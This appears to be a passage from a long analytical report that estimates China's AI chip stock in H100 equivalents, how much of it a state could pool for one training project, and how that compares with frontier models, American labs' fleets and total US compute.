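Power capacity can be a good check when an estimator knows which chips a company uses. The American cloud company CoreWeave had 850 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has 864 H100e for each megawatt of equipment power. Applying that ratio to CoreWeave gives 734,000 H100e, only 6% less than the 781,000 that Epoch AI calculated from the company's mix of chips.

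China's chips vary too much in compute per watt for a single ratio to convert power into compute. One gigawatt of equipment power would run about 680,000 H100s or 480,000 B200s, and the B200s would count as 1.2 million H100e if they were in Nvidia's rack systems. If an H20 server drew half as much power per chip as an H100 server, the same gigawatt would run H20s equivalent to only about 200,000 H100e. An estimate based on power could therefore be wrong by a factor of six even with perfect power data.

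The world average for power per H100 equivalent would be misleading too. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's 15 million H100 equivalents need more than 10 gigawatts, or roughly 670 watts each. CoreWeave's H100s each need 1,472 watts of equipment power. Much of the world's stock is newer and more efficient than China's, and Epoch AI notes that its power figures cover only the chips and that a whole data center draws about twice as much.

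National electricity data are even less precise. At 1,472 watts per H100e, China's 2.0 million H100e of owned chips would need about 3 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads would raise this to 4 gigawatts at the average efficiency that CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives for China's largest computing facilities. China had 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025. At 2.5 kilowatts each, the usual convention in Chinese statistics, they could supply about 34 gigawatts to equipment of all kinds. The 3 gigawatts for AI chips is less than a tenth of that, so a modest error in estimating the power used by ordinary servers could be as large as the power used by a million H100e.

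Analysts can use satellite images of cooling equipment and electrical substations to estimate an individual data center's power, then convert that power into a number of chips. Epoch AI's survey of large AI data centers combines such images with permits and company statements, but it covers only a minority of the world's AI compute. Images also don't show which chips are inside a building or whether it is full. Xinhua reports that only 71.4% of China's data center rack capacity was occupied in June 2026.

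Eight official hub regions contain nearly 90% of China's AI computing resources, according to Internet Info Agency, so analysts would at least know where to look for most of them. Large new campuses there would be the easiest to measure, but a survey limited to them would miss many smaller sites. One national platform alone monitors 1,129 computing facilities, CCPIT reports.

Electricity use over time could also help with the demand estimate. A chip draws much less power when idle, so meter readings from a few Chinese data centers with known equipment would show how busy their chips are. ChinaTalk had to guess how busy the chips were, and its guess determined the result.

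## How much of the stock a state could put to work on one project

China will own about 3.6 million H100e of AI chips by the end of 2026, but the largest known training run on Chinese chips used about 1% of that at most. A state that wanted a much bigger project would have to collect chips from many owners, connect them and write software that keeps them busy. An estimator can treat each obstacle as a factor and calculate, for each type of chip:

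usable compute = number of chips × peak speed × share still working × share that can be gathered × utilisation in the run

The usable share of the stock is the share still working multiplied by the share that can be gathered. Applying it to each part of the stock and adding up the results gives the compute available to the project. The usable share leaves out utilisation, which is the share of a chip's peak speed that does useful work during training, because every large cluster runs well below its peak speed. A comparison with American clusters therefore needs only the difference in utilisation between the two.

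The factors vary too much between chips for one national average to work. Regrouping the owned stock by chip gives this table:

| Chips | H100e | Share of owned stock | Use in a large training project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 1,060,000 | 30% | Mostly fast, but in many hands |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 839,000 | 24% | Largest group of one model |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 540,000 | 15% | Mostly the 950PR, which has slow memory |
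| Other Chinese makers' chips | 424,000 | 12% | Slow, with about ten makers' designs |
| Nvidia H20 | 224,000 | 6% | Better for inference |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 202,000 | 6% | Older and slower |
| Nvidia H800 and H200 | 156,000 | 4% | Fast |
| Nvidia A100 and A800, AMD chips | 122,000 | 3% | Old |

The mix is also shifting away from GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes. 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) cites the research firm IDC's count of about 2 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. For the first time, slightly more than half were not GPUs.

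### Chips that still work

The 385,000 H100e not yet installed at the end of the year were unavailable, and permanent failures remove more of the stock. The failure rate in China isn't public. The average H100e is about a year and a half old, because most of the stock arrived in 2025 and 2026. At a failure rate of 5% a year, about 7% would have failed by now, and at 10% a year, about 14%. At the lower rate, roughly 3.0 million H100e, or 83% of the stock, would be installed and working.

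Smuggled Nvidia chips probably fail permanently more often than Huawei's Ascend chips do, because Nvidia won't repair them. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to customers such as Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to keep their systems running, according to Epoch AI.

Temporary faults matter too, because one faulty chip can stop thousands of others that are waiting for its results. According to 量子位, a team at China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, said its large cluster of Chinese chips was available more than 96% of the time and that it had cut recovery from a fault from three hours to minutes. The team compared that availability with about 90% for the cluster of more than 16,000 Nvidia chips on which Meta trained an earlier Llama model. The comparison may favor China Telecom, since faults become more frequent as a cluster grows, but it suggests that reliability is no longer the main obstacle.

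### Many owners

Epoch AI calculated in July 2025 that Huawei's Ascend chips could together, in theory, perform 10^28 operations a year. It doubted that they could produce a leading model, partly because dozens of developers shared the chips and used many for inference. ChinaTalk similarly argues that Chinese companies would have to concentrate their compute more than any American developer does to make up for weaker chips, and that they compete too fiercely for that to be easy.

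The known clusters of Chinese chips are small compared with the national total. 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026) lists an Ascend cluster of about 30,000 cards at iFlytek and a Baidu cluster of 34,000 of the company's own Kunlun chips. It also reports that Meituan, the food-delivery company, trained a model on 50,000 Ascends. Even if each of those Ascends is a complete 910C, together they equal about 40,000 H100e. Baidu's cluster equals only about 4,400 H100e at the average rating of Baidu's chips.

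Many other chips sit in much smaller groups. If the working stock were spread evenly over the 1,129 computing facilities that one national platform monitors, each would hold fewer than 3,000 H100e. Smuggled chips may be the most scattered, because many dealers sell a few dozen at a time.

The least disruptive way for a state to gather chips is to buy new ones, because this takes none from existing users. Huawei's output for 2026 is about 880,000 H100e, so an order for a fifth of it would provide 176,000. State-owned phone companies could contribute next. China Telecom already took the chips for its latest model from a larger working cluster.

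Taking chips from private companies would be harder. Beijing has already steered their purchases of the H20 and H200, but stopping a purchase is easier than taking over a running data center. The state could leave the chips where they are and demand computing time on them, or move them to a new site, which would take months and break some of them. Owners of smuggled chips have an extra reason not to disclose them.

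### Idle chips and busy ones

A state could use idle chips without taking them from other users. But some of those in provincial data centers are idle because they are slow or hard to program, and these problems would also affect a large training run. Chips that are idle only at night would add little unless the project could stop and restart every day.

The leading developers have little computing power to spare. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that MiniMax's founder gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 in December 2026 and blamed a shortage of computing power. Taking chips from such a company would slow its next model, and the state project would probably need the same company's engineers.

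Ordinary users could be affected less. China's current AI services need at least roughly half a million H100e. If the state took 1.4 million of the 3.0 million H100e in working order, 1.6 million would be left, much of it in inference chips such as the H20 and the 950PR. Some services would still have to move to other chips, because companies such as ByteDance and Tencent have planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep Nvidia's for training.

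### Many weak chips or a few strong ones

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in a podcast interview in spring 2026 that China already had enough compute to build frontier AI. He said it could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many, since energy there was practically free. "AI is a parallel computing problem, isn't it?" he asked. He also said that China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips, but ChinaTalk points out that such a figure would include the simple chips in cars and washing machines, which are useless for training a language model.

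ChinaTalk answered with two imaginary countries, Nvidiana and Huaweiopolis, that each have 2 million H100e:

| | Nvidiana | Huaweiopolis |
|---|---|---|
| Newest chips | 300,000, in a few purpose-built sites | 50,000, scattered |
| Middle tier | 600,000 H100s and H800s | 450,000 older Nvidia chips and Ascends |
| Older or weaker chips | 650,000 | 6.5 million |
| All chips | 1.55 million | 7 million |

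ChinaTalk concludes that Nvidiana can train the next generation of frontier models and Huaweiopolis cannot, however many chips it adds. The totals are less precise than they seem. Counting a Blackwell as 2.4 H100e, an A100 as 0.31 and an H20 as 0.15 gives Nvidiana about 1.5 million H100e and Huaweiopolis about 1.3 million. Nvidiana could reach 2 million if many of its newest chips came from Nvidia's faster Rubin generation. Either way, the two totals are close enough for the example to work.

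The real China falls between Huaweiopolis, whose chips average 0.29 H100e each, and Nvidiana, whose chips average 1.29. It will own between 7 and 8 million AI chips at the end of 2026, averaging a little under half an H100e each.

ChinaTalk gives three reasons why the weaker stock would do worse, including numerical precision and memory bandwidth. Newer chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers at about twice their 8-bit speed, a gain that H100e figures leave out. Nvidia's B300 is about five times as fast as the Ascend 950 at 8 bits but, according to Epoch AI, nearly seven times as fast at 4 bits. Memory bandwidth affects inference more than training.

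The third reason, the network, matters most for a state that wants to gather chips. Chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and each exchange is slower than reading from a chip's own memory. ChinaTalk gives the example of eight B200s, which together can read 64 terabytes a second from memory but send only 14.4 terabytes a second to each other. A training run on weaker chips has to be split into more pieces, so it needs more of these exchanges.

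### What Huawei's linked systems can make up

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by putting far more of them on one fast network. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's standard Blackwell rack links 72 chips. One CloudMatrix has about 300 H100e, compared with 180 for a rack of B300s. Each 910C can send 0.4 terabytes a second to the others, and each B300 can send 0.9. The CloudMatrix therefore has more combined bandwidth, but it uses more than five times as many chips.

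These systems suit mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many separate parts ("experts") for each token. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips gives the model more memory and leaves each chip with less to do. The messages between chips are small, so the bandwidth of each connection matters less than how quickly a chip can send and receive them.

The advantage shrinks as the systems grow. Huawei's next one, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in late 2026 and will link 8,192 chips. Epoch AI explains that it connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the whole system. Huawei says each chip can send data into the network at 1 terabyte a second, but data for a chip in another pod has to cross shared links that may be congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much this slows a real job. The extra switches and optical parts also use more power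 and add more components that can fail.

Software can keep most traffic on the fast links. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), from China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab, describes splitting a model across the chips inside each linked system and keeping a full copy in every system. Only the gradients, the corrections each copy computes, then have to cross the slower connections between systems. In a test on 1,024 processors, this arrangement cut one training step from 36.4 seconds to 31.8.

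The same idea could in principle work between cities. At two bytes each, the gradients for China Telecom's 285-billion-parameter model take about 570 gigabytes, which a dedicated connection of 1 terabit a second could carry in under five seconds. For a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the transfer would take about 26 seconds, nearly as long as a training step in the test, although it can overlap with other work. A state could probably join a few large sites this way, but joining hundreds of small ones would require many more connections, and the slowest site would delay all the others.

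### Training on Ascend chips

Until 2026, the record of training large models on Ascends was poor. Developers called CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, unstable and badly documented. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek reportedly trained V4 on Nvidia chips as well and used Ascends only to run it.

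The software for Huawei's Ascend chips is still weaker than Nvidia's, even for inference. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) found that the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, and that the supported features vary by version. In June, Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in inference but were struggling with training.

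The latest models trained on Chinese chips are strong evidence the other way. A few weeks after Feng's article, Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* says that training and deployment ran entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", and that the team never had to go back to an earlier saved version. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* puts the cluster at more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Meituan hasn't named the maker, but 数智前线 reports that the chips were Ascends.

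| Model | Chips | H100e | Work done on Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan's LongCat-2.0 | More than 50,000, reportedly Ascends | 20,000–40,000 | All training |
| China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | 3,200–6,500 | All training |
| Baidu's Ernie 5.1 | Kunlun chips, from a cluster of 34,000 | Up to 4,400 | Training |
| DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model | 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | 400–800 | Only the final stage, post-training |

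The ranges for Ascends reflect uncertainty about whether a source is counting whole chips or half-chips. *IndexServe* (2026) describes a Huawei system with 768 "910C NPUs", connected in pairs, with 64 gigabytes of memory each. A complete 910C has two dies and 128 gigabytes, so each of these NPUs must be half a chip. China Telecom's lab gives the count for Xing4.1-Preview as 8,192 cards, but 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026), which relays Huawei's announcement, calls them NPUs, so the lower figure is more likely for that model.

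The last row of the table comes from James (2026), *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. DeepSeek itself may now go further and train its V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips, according to a Chinese newspaper's industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) found that a growing number of Chinese labs were trying to move earlier stages of training to domestic chips.

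These successes took years of work. Meituan started in 2023 and had to write many basic routines that Nvidia's customers get ready-made. Huawei assigned several hundred people to iFlytek's first models on Ascends, and at the peak more than 1,000 engineers were working at iFlytek's headquarters. A state could put such teams on one project, but it would need different expertise for each maker's chips.

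Problems also change with scale. China Telecom's lab found that reserving processor cores for training tasks raised speed by 1–2% on 512 accelerators but by 5–10% on 8,192, which implies that the interference this removed was much worse in the larger cluster. The lab is now training a model with over a trillion parameters. At one point this model predicted its training data better than the 285-billion-parameter one but scored worse on tests, and the team traced the fault to small numerical differences between the training and inference software. A run on 500,000 chips would probably cause more unexpected problems.

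### Utilisation on Ascends and on Nvidia chips

Meituan's throughput gives a rough measure of how well its chips worked. According to 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, the cluster processed more than 1 trillion tokens a day. The model uses about 48 billion of its parameters for each token, and training takes about six operations per parameter used:

6 × 48 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP a day

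Divided among 50,000 chips, this is about 67 trillion operations a second per chip. That is 8.5% of the 16-bit peak speed if each chip is a complete 910C, or 17% if each is a single die. At this rate, training on 35 trillion tokens would take 35 days, which fits 数智前线's report that training lasted a little over a month.

Nvidia chips don't reach very high utilisation on models of this kind either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also counts six operations per parameter, gives 21% of 16-bit peak speed on B300s when the run was going smoothly, and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. By this comparison, Meituan got 40% to 80% as much useful work from each unit of peak speed as the Beam run did.

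Other measurements show a similar or smaller gap. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek found a 910C to be about 60% as fast as an H100. Its specifications imply 79%, so it reached about three-quarters of its expected speed relative to the H100. China Telecom's team said in a promotional broadcast that its Ascends at first did 60% of the work of Nvidia chips with equal peak speed, and 93% after tuning. A trillion-parameter model may be harder to tune. A central value of 60% for large runs seems reasonable.

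Meituan's result can also be used to check Huang's suggestion of using four or ten times as many chips. At 21% utilisation, a B300 does about 470 trillion useful operations a second, seven times as many as one of Meituan's chips. Matching 100,000 B300s would take about 700,000 of Meituan's chips. Huawei will have made only about 1.08 million 910Cs by the end of 2026, so one project would need nearly two-thirds of them, or one-third if Meituan counted each die as a chip.

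Huang was therefore right that using more chips can make up for weaker ones, at least up to the scale Meituan has reached, and ChinaTalk was too pessimistic about training on weaker chips. For example, it rated the 910C slightly below the H20 for training, but an H20 would need to run at 45% of its 16-bit peak to match one of Meituan's chips. ChinaTalk's point about concentration holds up better, since no Chinese company has anything like 700,000 Ascends.

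### Electricity

China is better placed on power. Even 1.4 million H100e would need only about 2 gigawatts for equipment if they drew power at the H100's rate, and somewhat more with less efficient Chinese chips. The country's data center racks could nominally supply about 17 times the 2 gigawatts.

Most of the empty racks would be of little use, though, because one server with eight H100s draws nearly 12 kilowatts, almost five times what a standard rack provides. The state would have to build new halls or refit old ones with stronger power supplies and cooling. If it wanted everything in one place, it would also need a grid connection that could carry the output of a big power station. China is good at solving construction problems like these, and they would probably delay a project by months rather than limit its size.

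### Chips hidden from an international agreement

A state might also want to conceal chips, for instance under a treaty that required countries to declare them. There seems to be no published estimate of how much compute it could hide, but the uncertainty in outside estimates gives a starting point. China could own 3.6 million H100e and declare 2.6 million, and the declared figure would still fall within the range that outsiders consider plausible. Inspectors would need other evidence to show that the undeclared 1 million existed.

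Using chips in secret would be harder than leaving them off a list. One million H100 equivalents in one place would need about 1.5 gigawatts, and a site that large would stand out in satellite images. Split across fifty sites, they would need about 30 megawatts per site and could pass for ordinary data centers, but the sites would have to train over long-distance connections or do separate work. The best chips to hide would be smuggled and Chinese-made ones, because Nvidia's records would help inspectors trace legal purchases.

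### Low, middle and high usable shares

The shares below are judgements based on the evidence above. They apply to the owned stock of 3.6 million H100e and exclude compute rented abroad. In the last column, each H100e of Ascend chips counts as 0.6 H100e to allow for their lower utilisation.

| Case | Chips gathered | H100e | Usable share | H100e after the Ascend adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
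| Low | A fifth of Huawei's yearly output | 180,000 | 5% | 110,000 |
| Middle | Half of the working 910Cs and a fifth of the fast Nvidia chips | 550,000 | 15% | 410,000 |
| High | 90% of the 910Cs, two-thirds of the fast Nvidia chips and a third of the 950s | 1.4 million | 40% | 1.1 million |

In the low case, the state buys new chips and does not draw on those that private owners already hold. The project would still be four to nine times the size of the cluster owned by Meituan, a delivery company. The share could be lower if Beijing never attempts such a project, but a government that made it a priority could surely outbid Meituan for chips.

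The middle case assumes that the state also takes over some existing clusters. About 700,000 H100e of 910Cs should be working at the end of 2026, and the state could plausibly take half of them because Huawei knows its customers and can support the chips. About 1 million H100e of fast Nvidia chips (the smuggled ones, the H800s and the H200s) should also be working. The middle case includes only a fifth of these because many are in small groups or belong to companies that need them for their own models.

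For the high case, Beijing would have to treat the project almost as a war effort, with a year or more to prepare. The project would stop most private training in China and depend on engineers from rival companies working together. Using much more than 40% of the stock would mean adding old A100s, H20s and a dozen kinds of slow Chinese chips, and the extra compute wouldn't justify the work.

In the middle and high cases, a single training run would use only part of the project's compute, because Nvidia and Huawei chips use different software and run at different speeds. The largest group of chips that could train one model together would be about 350,000 H100e in the middle case and 670,000 in the high case. The other chips could still run experiments or generate practice answers for the model to learn from. China Telecom's lab already generates such answers on separate chips from those that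 update the model.

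## Comparing the pool with the compute behind today's frontier models

In 100 days, China's working AI chips could in theory do about nine times as much computation as OpenAI needed to train GPT-6 Astra, one of the leading models of 2026. But those chips have only about half the computing capacity of OpenAI's fleet at the end of that year, and less than a tenth of all the AI compute in the United States. An analyst who uses only the training comparison can easily conclude that chip controls have failed, while one who uses only the capacity comparisons can easily conclude that they have worked.

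### From chips to training FLOP

Four numbers determine how much training a group of chips can do:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is again the share of peak speed that a chip achieves, not the share of time it is in use. If the chips are counted in H100e, the peak speed is that of one H100. The calculations below use the H100's 16-bit speed, 989 trillion operations a second, because Huawei's Ascend 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit floating-point numbers.

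About 3 million H100e of the chips China owns should be installed and working at the end of 2026. At 35% utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they could perform:

3 million × 989 trillion × 0.35 × 8.64 million ≈ 9 × 10^27 FLOP

Over 100 days, each H100e contributes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 33,000 H100e and a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 330,000.

The formula gives a plausible training time for a known case. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s and used about twice as much compute as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the Llama run would have lasted 88 days at 35% utilisation.

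A state could gather only part of the 3 million H100e for one project. This table applies the formula to the low, middle and high usable shares, counting Ascends at 60% of their rating because of their lower utilisation:

| Case | Whole project (H100e) | FLOP in 100 days | Largest group that could train one model (H100e) | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 110,000 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 110,000 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
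| Middle | 410,000 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 210,000 | 6.3 × 10^26 |
| High | 1.1 million | 3.3 × 10^27 | 670,000 | 2.0 × 10^27 |

These results may be too high, because 35% is generous for the mixture-of-experts models that most developers now build. The adjustment for Ascends reduces it to 21%, but Meituan got only 8.5% to 17% training LongCat-2.0. At Meituan's rates, the low case would yield 1.3 to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest group in the middle case would yield 2.5 to 5.1 × 10^26. The largest group in the high case consists of Nvidia chips, and its total would fall by half, to about 10^27, at the 18% that the Beam team achieved on B300s. Training in 8-bit numbers could recover up to a factor of two on Nvidia chips, and any project could also raise its total by running for longer than 100 days.

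### What it took to train the leading models

AI labs usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders have to infer most of the figures. On 4 December 2026, however, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

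| Model | Training FLOP | H100e needed for 100 days | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | nearly 10^27 | 330,000 | Press figure, probably an outside estimate |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026) | 3 × 10^26 | 100,000 | One commentator's guess |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | below 10^26 | below 33,000 | Disclosed by Anthropic |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan, 2026) | 10^25 | 3,300 | Calculated from the reported speed and length of the run |
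| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 170,000 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1,200 | Calculated from reported chip-hours, at 35% utilisation |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7,000 | Press figure, probably an outside estimate |

The two OpenAI figures come from *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of a New York Times article by Bhatia (2026). Bhatia also says that GPT-6 Astra took more than 50 million times as many calculations as GPT-1, which works out to at least 9 × 10^26. OpenAI reached this scale later than its earlier releases suggested it would. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP in 2025 if it had been as big a step up as the GPT models before it.

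Anthropic's statement is the most reliable entry for 2026, but it gives only an upper limit, and only for "most" models. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the limit includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main phase of training. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the company's largest models could still have used more than 10^26. The table's figure for Fable 5 is Nesov's working assumption.

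Inferred compute figures can be far off. Nesov previously estimated Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP but now thinks several of them were probably below 10^26, which would make the earlier figure at least three times too high for those models. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 could be wrong by a similar factor. Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 also looks high now if most of Anthropic's models are below that threshold. Anthropic had expected to pass the threshold by a wide margin. It said in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note carried by Willison (2025).

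The table has no 2026 model from Google, Meta or xAI, so the comparisons below rely on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also lacks the models that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained abroad on Nvidia chips, and those may well have used more compute than LongCat-2.0. LongCat-2.0, which was trained entirely on Chinese chips, used about half as much compute as GPT-4 and a hundredth as much as GPT-6 Astra.

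The strongest models are also unreleased. In November 2026, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI also has an unreleased model that is stronger than its public ones. A state that matched today's public models would therefore still be behind the models these labs use internally.

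### Against one final training run

The pool looks ample compared with a single training run. The working stock could perform 9 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, which is nine times what GPT-6 Astra took and at least 90 times what most of the year's Claude models took.

The more realistic cases leave less margin for training the largest models. To perform 10^27 FLOP, the state would need about 50 days in the high case, 160 days in the middle case and 300 days in the low case. Only in the high case would the run fit within the few months that training usually takes. The state could accept a longer run, but more chips would fail during it, and the model would be further out of date by the time it was finished.

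The state could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in all three cases. In the low case, where it buys a fifth of Huawei's yearly output, the run would take about a month, or two and a half months at the lowest utilisation consistent with Meituan's figures. Meituan's own cluster, which performed about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP a day, could do it in a little under a year.

Rented compute would add about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days if Chinese companies could use all of it for training. Even without it, the chips inside China are enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP and possibly one of 10^27.

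The comparison leaves out the compute a lab uses before the final run. Developers try out many designs on smaller models, and some large runs fail. Producing training data and practice tasks also takes chips. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, but he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research because of these other uses.

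### Against the whole fleet of one lab

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers had for all purposes, including research, training and service to users, at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100e | 90% interval | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI's disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, times a judged share of 46% |
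| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, times a judged share of 52% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Known data centers, mainly in Memphis |

Only OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, and Epoch AI had to infer which chips that power runs. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the capacity-based estimate. Anthropic's figure comes from what a rival told its own investors, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error. For Google and Meta, the main uncertainty is how many chips go to frontier AI rather than to advertising, recommendations and, at Google, cloud customers.

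At the end of 2025, the chips running in China totalled about 1.75 million H100e, roughly the same as OpenAI's fleet. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If OpenAI filled the additional capacity with Blackwells, at about 1,200 H100e per megawatt, its fleet would be 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e. Epoch AI itself expects fourfold growth, which would bring the fleet to 7 million. China would have about 3.2 million H100e installed by then, roughly half as much.

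Anthropic seems to be catching up with OpenAI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter that draws on reporting by The Information, puts its capacity at 5 gigawatts in 2026, which would be 4.3 to 5.5 million H100e, depending on the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs came to almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Some of its new capacity comes from xAI, a competitor, which agreed to rent it the entire Colossus 1 data center. That site has about 300,000 H100e, more than the largest group of chips that could train one model in the middle case, after the Ascend adjustment.

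Comparing a whole country with one company overstates China's position, because Chinese developers have to share the national stock. It would be fairer to compare OpenAI with the biggest Chinese developer, ByteDance. If the forecast for Johor was right, ByteDance's two known clusters abroad would have about 715,000 H100e, a little over a tenth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2026. ByteDance also has chips in China, but their number isn't public.

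Unlike a company such as OpenAI, a state project wouldn't have to use compute to serve a billion users. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training, so a state project should be compared with the research and training half. That half was about 870,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and would be around 3 million a year later if the split stayed the same. The high case, at 1.1 million H100e, is more than a third of the 3 million, and the middle case is about a seventh.

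The research half also gives a rough idea of what a frontier model costs in full. If it had stayed at 870,000 H100e throughout 2026, it could have performed 9.5 × 10^27 FLOP at 35% utilisation, about ten times the final run for GPT-6 Astra. This fits Epoch AI's finding that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and not to final runs. Suppose, then, that a state needs ten times the compute of the final run for the whole project:

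| Case | Time for a model with a 10^26 FLOP final run | Time for a model with a 10^27 FLOP final run |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 months | 8 years |
| Middle | 3 months | 2 years |
| High | 1 month | 10 months |

The factor of ten is only an illustration. OpenAI's research covers several models and products at once, and a follower can skip many experiments because others have published the results or spies have stolen them. But a less experienced team could waste more runs. Anthropic may soon provide better evidence. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs regularly report how they allocate their compute.

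Even with these uncertainties, counting the compute for the whole project changes the conclusion for the largest models. In the middle case, the state could finish a 10^27 FLOP final run in about five months, but the whole project would take about two years. OpenAI would probably have a better model by then.

### Against all American compute

The gap between the United States and China is widest when comparing their total compute. About 72% (14.4 million) of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 ended up in the United States. China owned 2.0 million, about a seventh as much.

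The ratio has worsened for China since then. Epoch AI says the world's stock tripled in 2025, so companies must have bought about 13 million H100e that year. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, they would add 33 million and bring the world total to 53 million. If the stock tripled again instead, it would reach 60 million. With the same 72% share, the United States would have 38 to 43 million H100e at the end of 2026, compared with 3.6 million in China.

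| Comparison | China | United States | China's amount as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One final run, 2026 | 9 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days | 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra | 900% |
| One lab's fleet, end of 2025 | 1.75 million H100e running | 1.74 million H100e at OpenAI | 100% |
| One lab's fleet, end of 2026 | 3.2 million H100e installed | 5.5–7 million H100e at OpenAI | 45–60% |
| All compute, end of 2025 | 2.0 million H100e owned | 14.4 million H100e | 14% |
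| All compute, end of 2026 | 3.6 million H100e owned | 38–43 million H100e | 8–9% |

The last comparison is of little use for judging training capacity. No American project could use all 40 million H100e either, and the five labs together probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Comparing China's usable share of 410,000 H100e with the whole American stock would misleadingly suggest that the United States has a hundred times as much.

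This comparison is more useful for judging how widely each country could use AI. Once a model exists, the number of copies that can write software, analyse intelligence or do research depends on how many chips are available to run them. For this purpose, measuring in H100e probably understates the American lead, because the newest chips improve more in inference than in arithmetic speed, and American companies have far more of them. China's H20s are also better at inference than their H100e rating suggests, but they make up only 6% of the stock China owns.

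### Ratio or sufficiency

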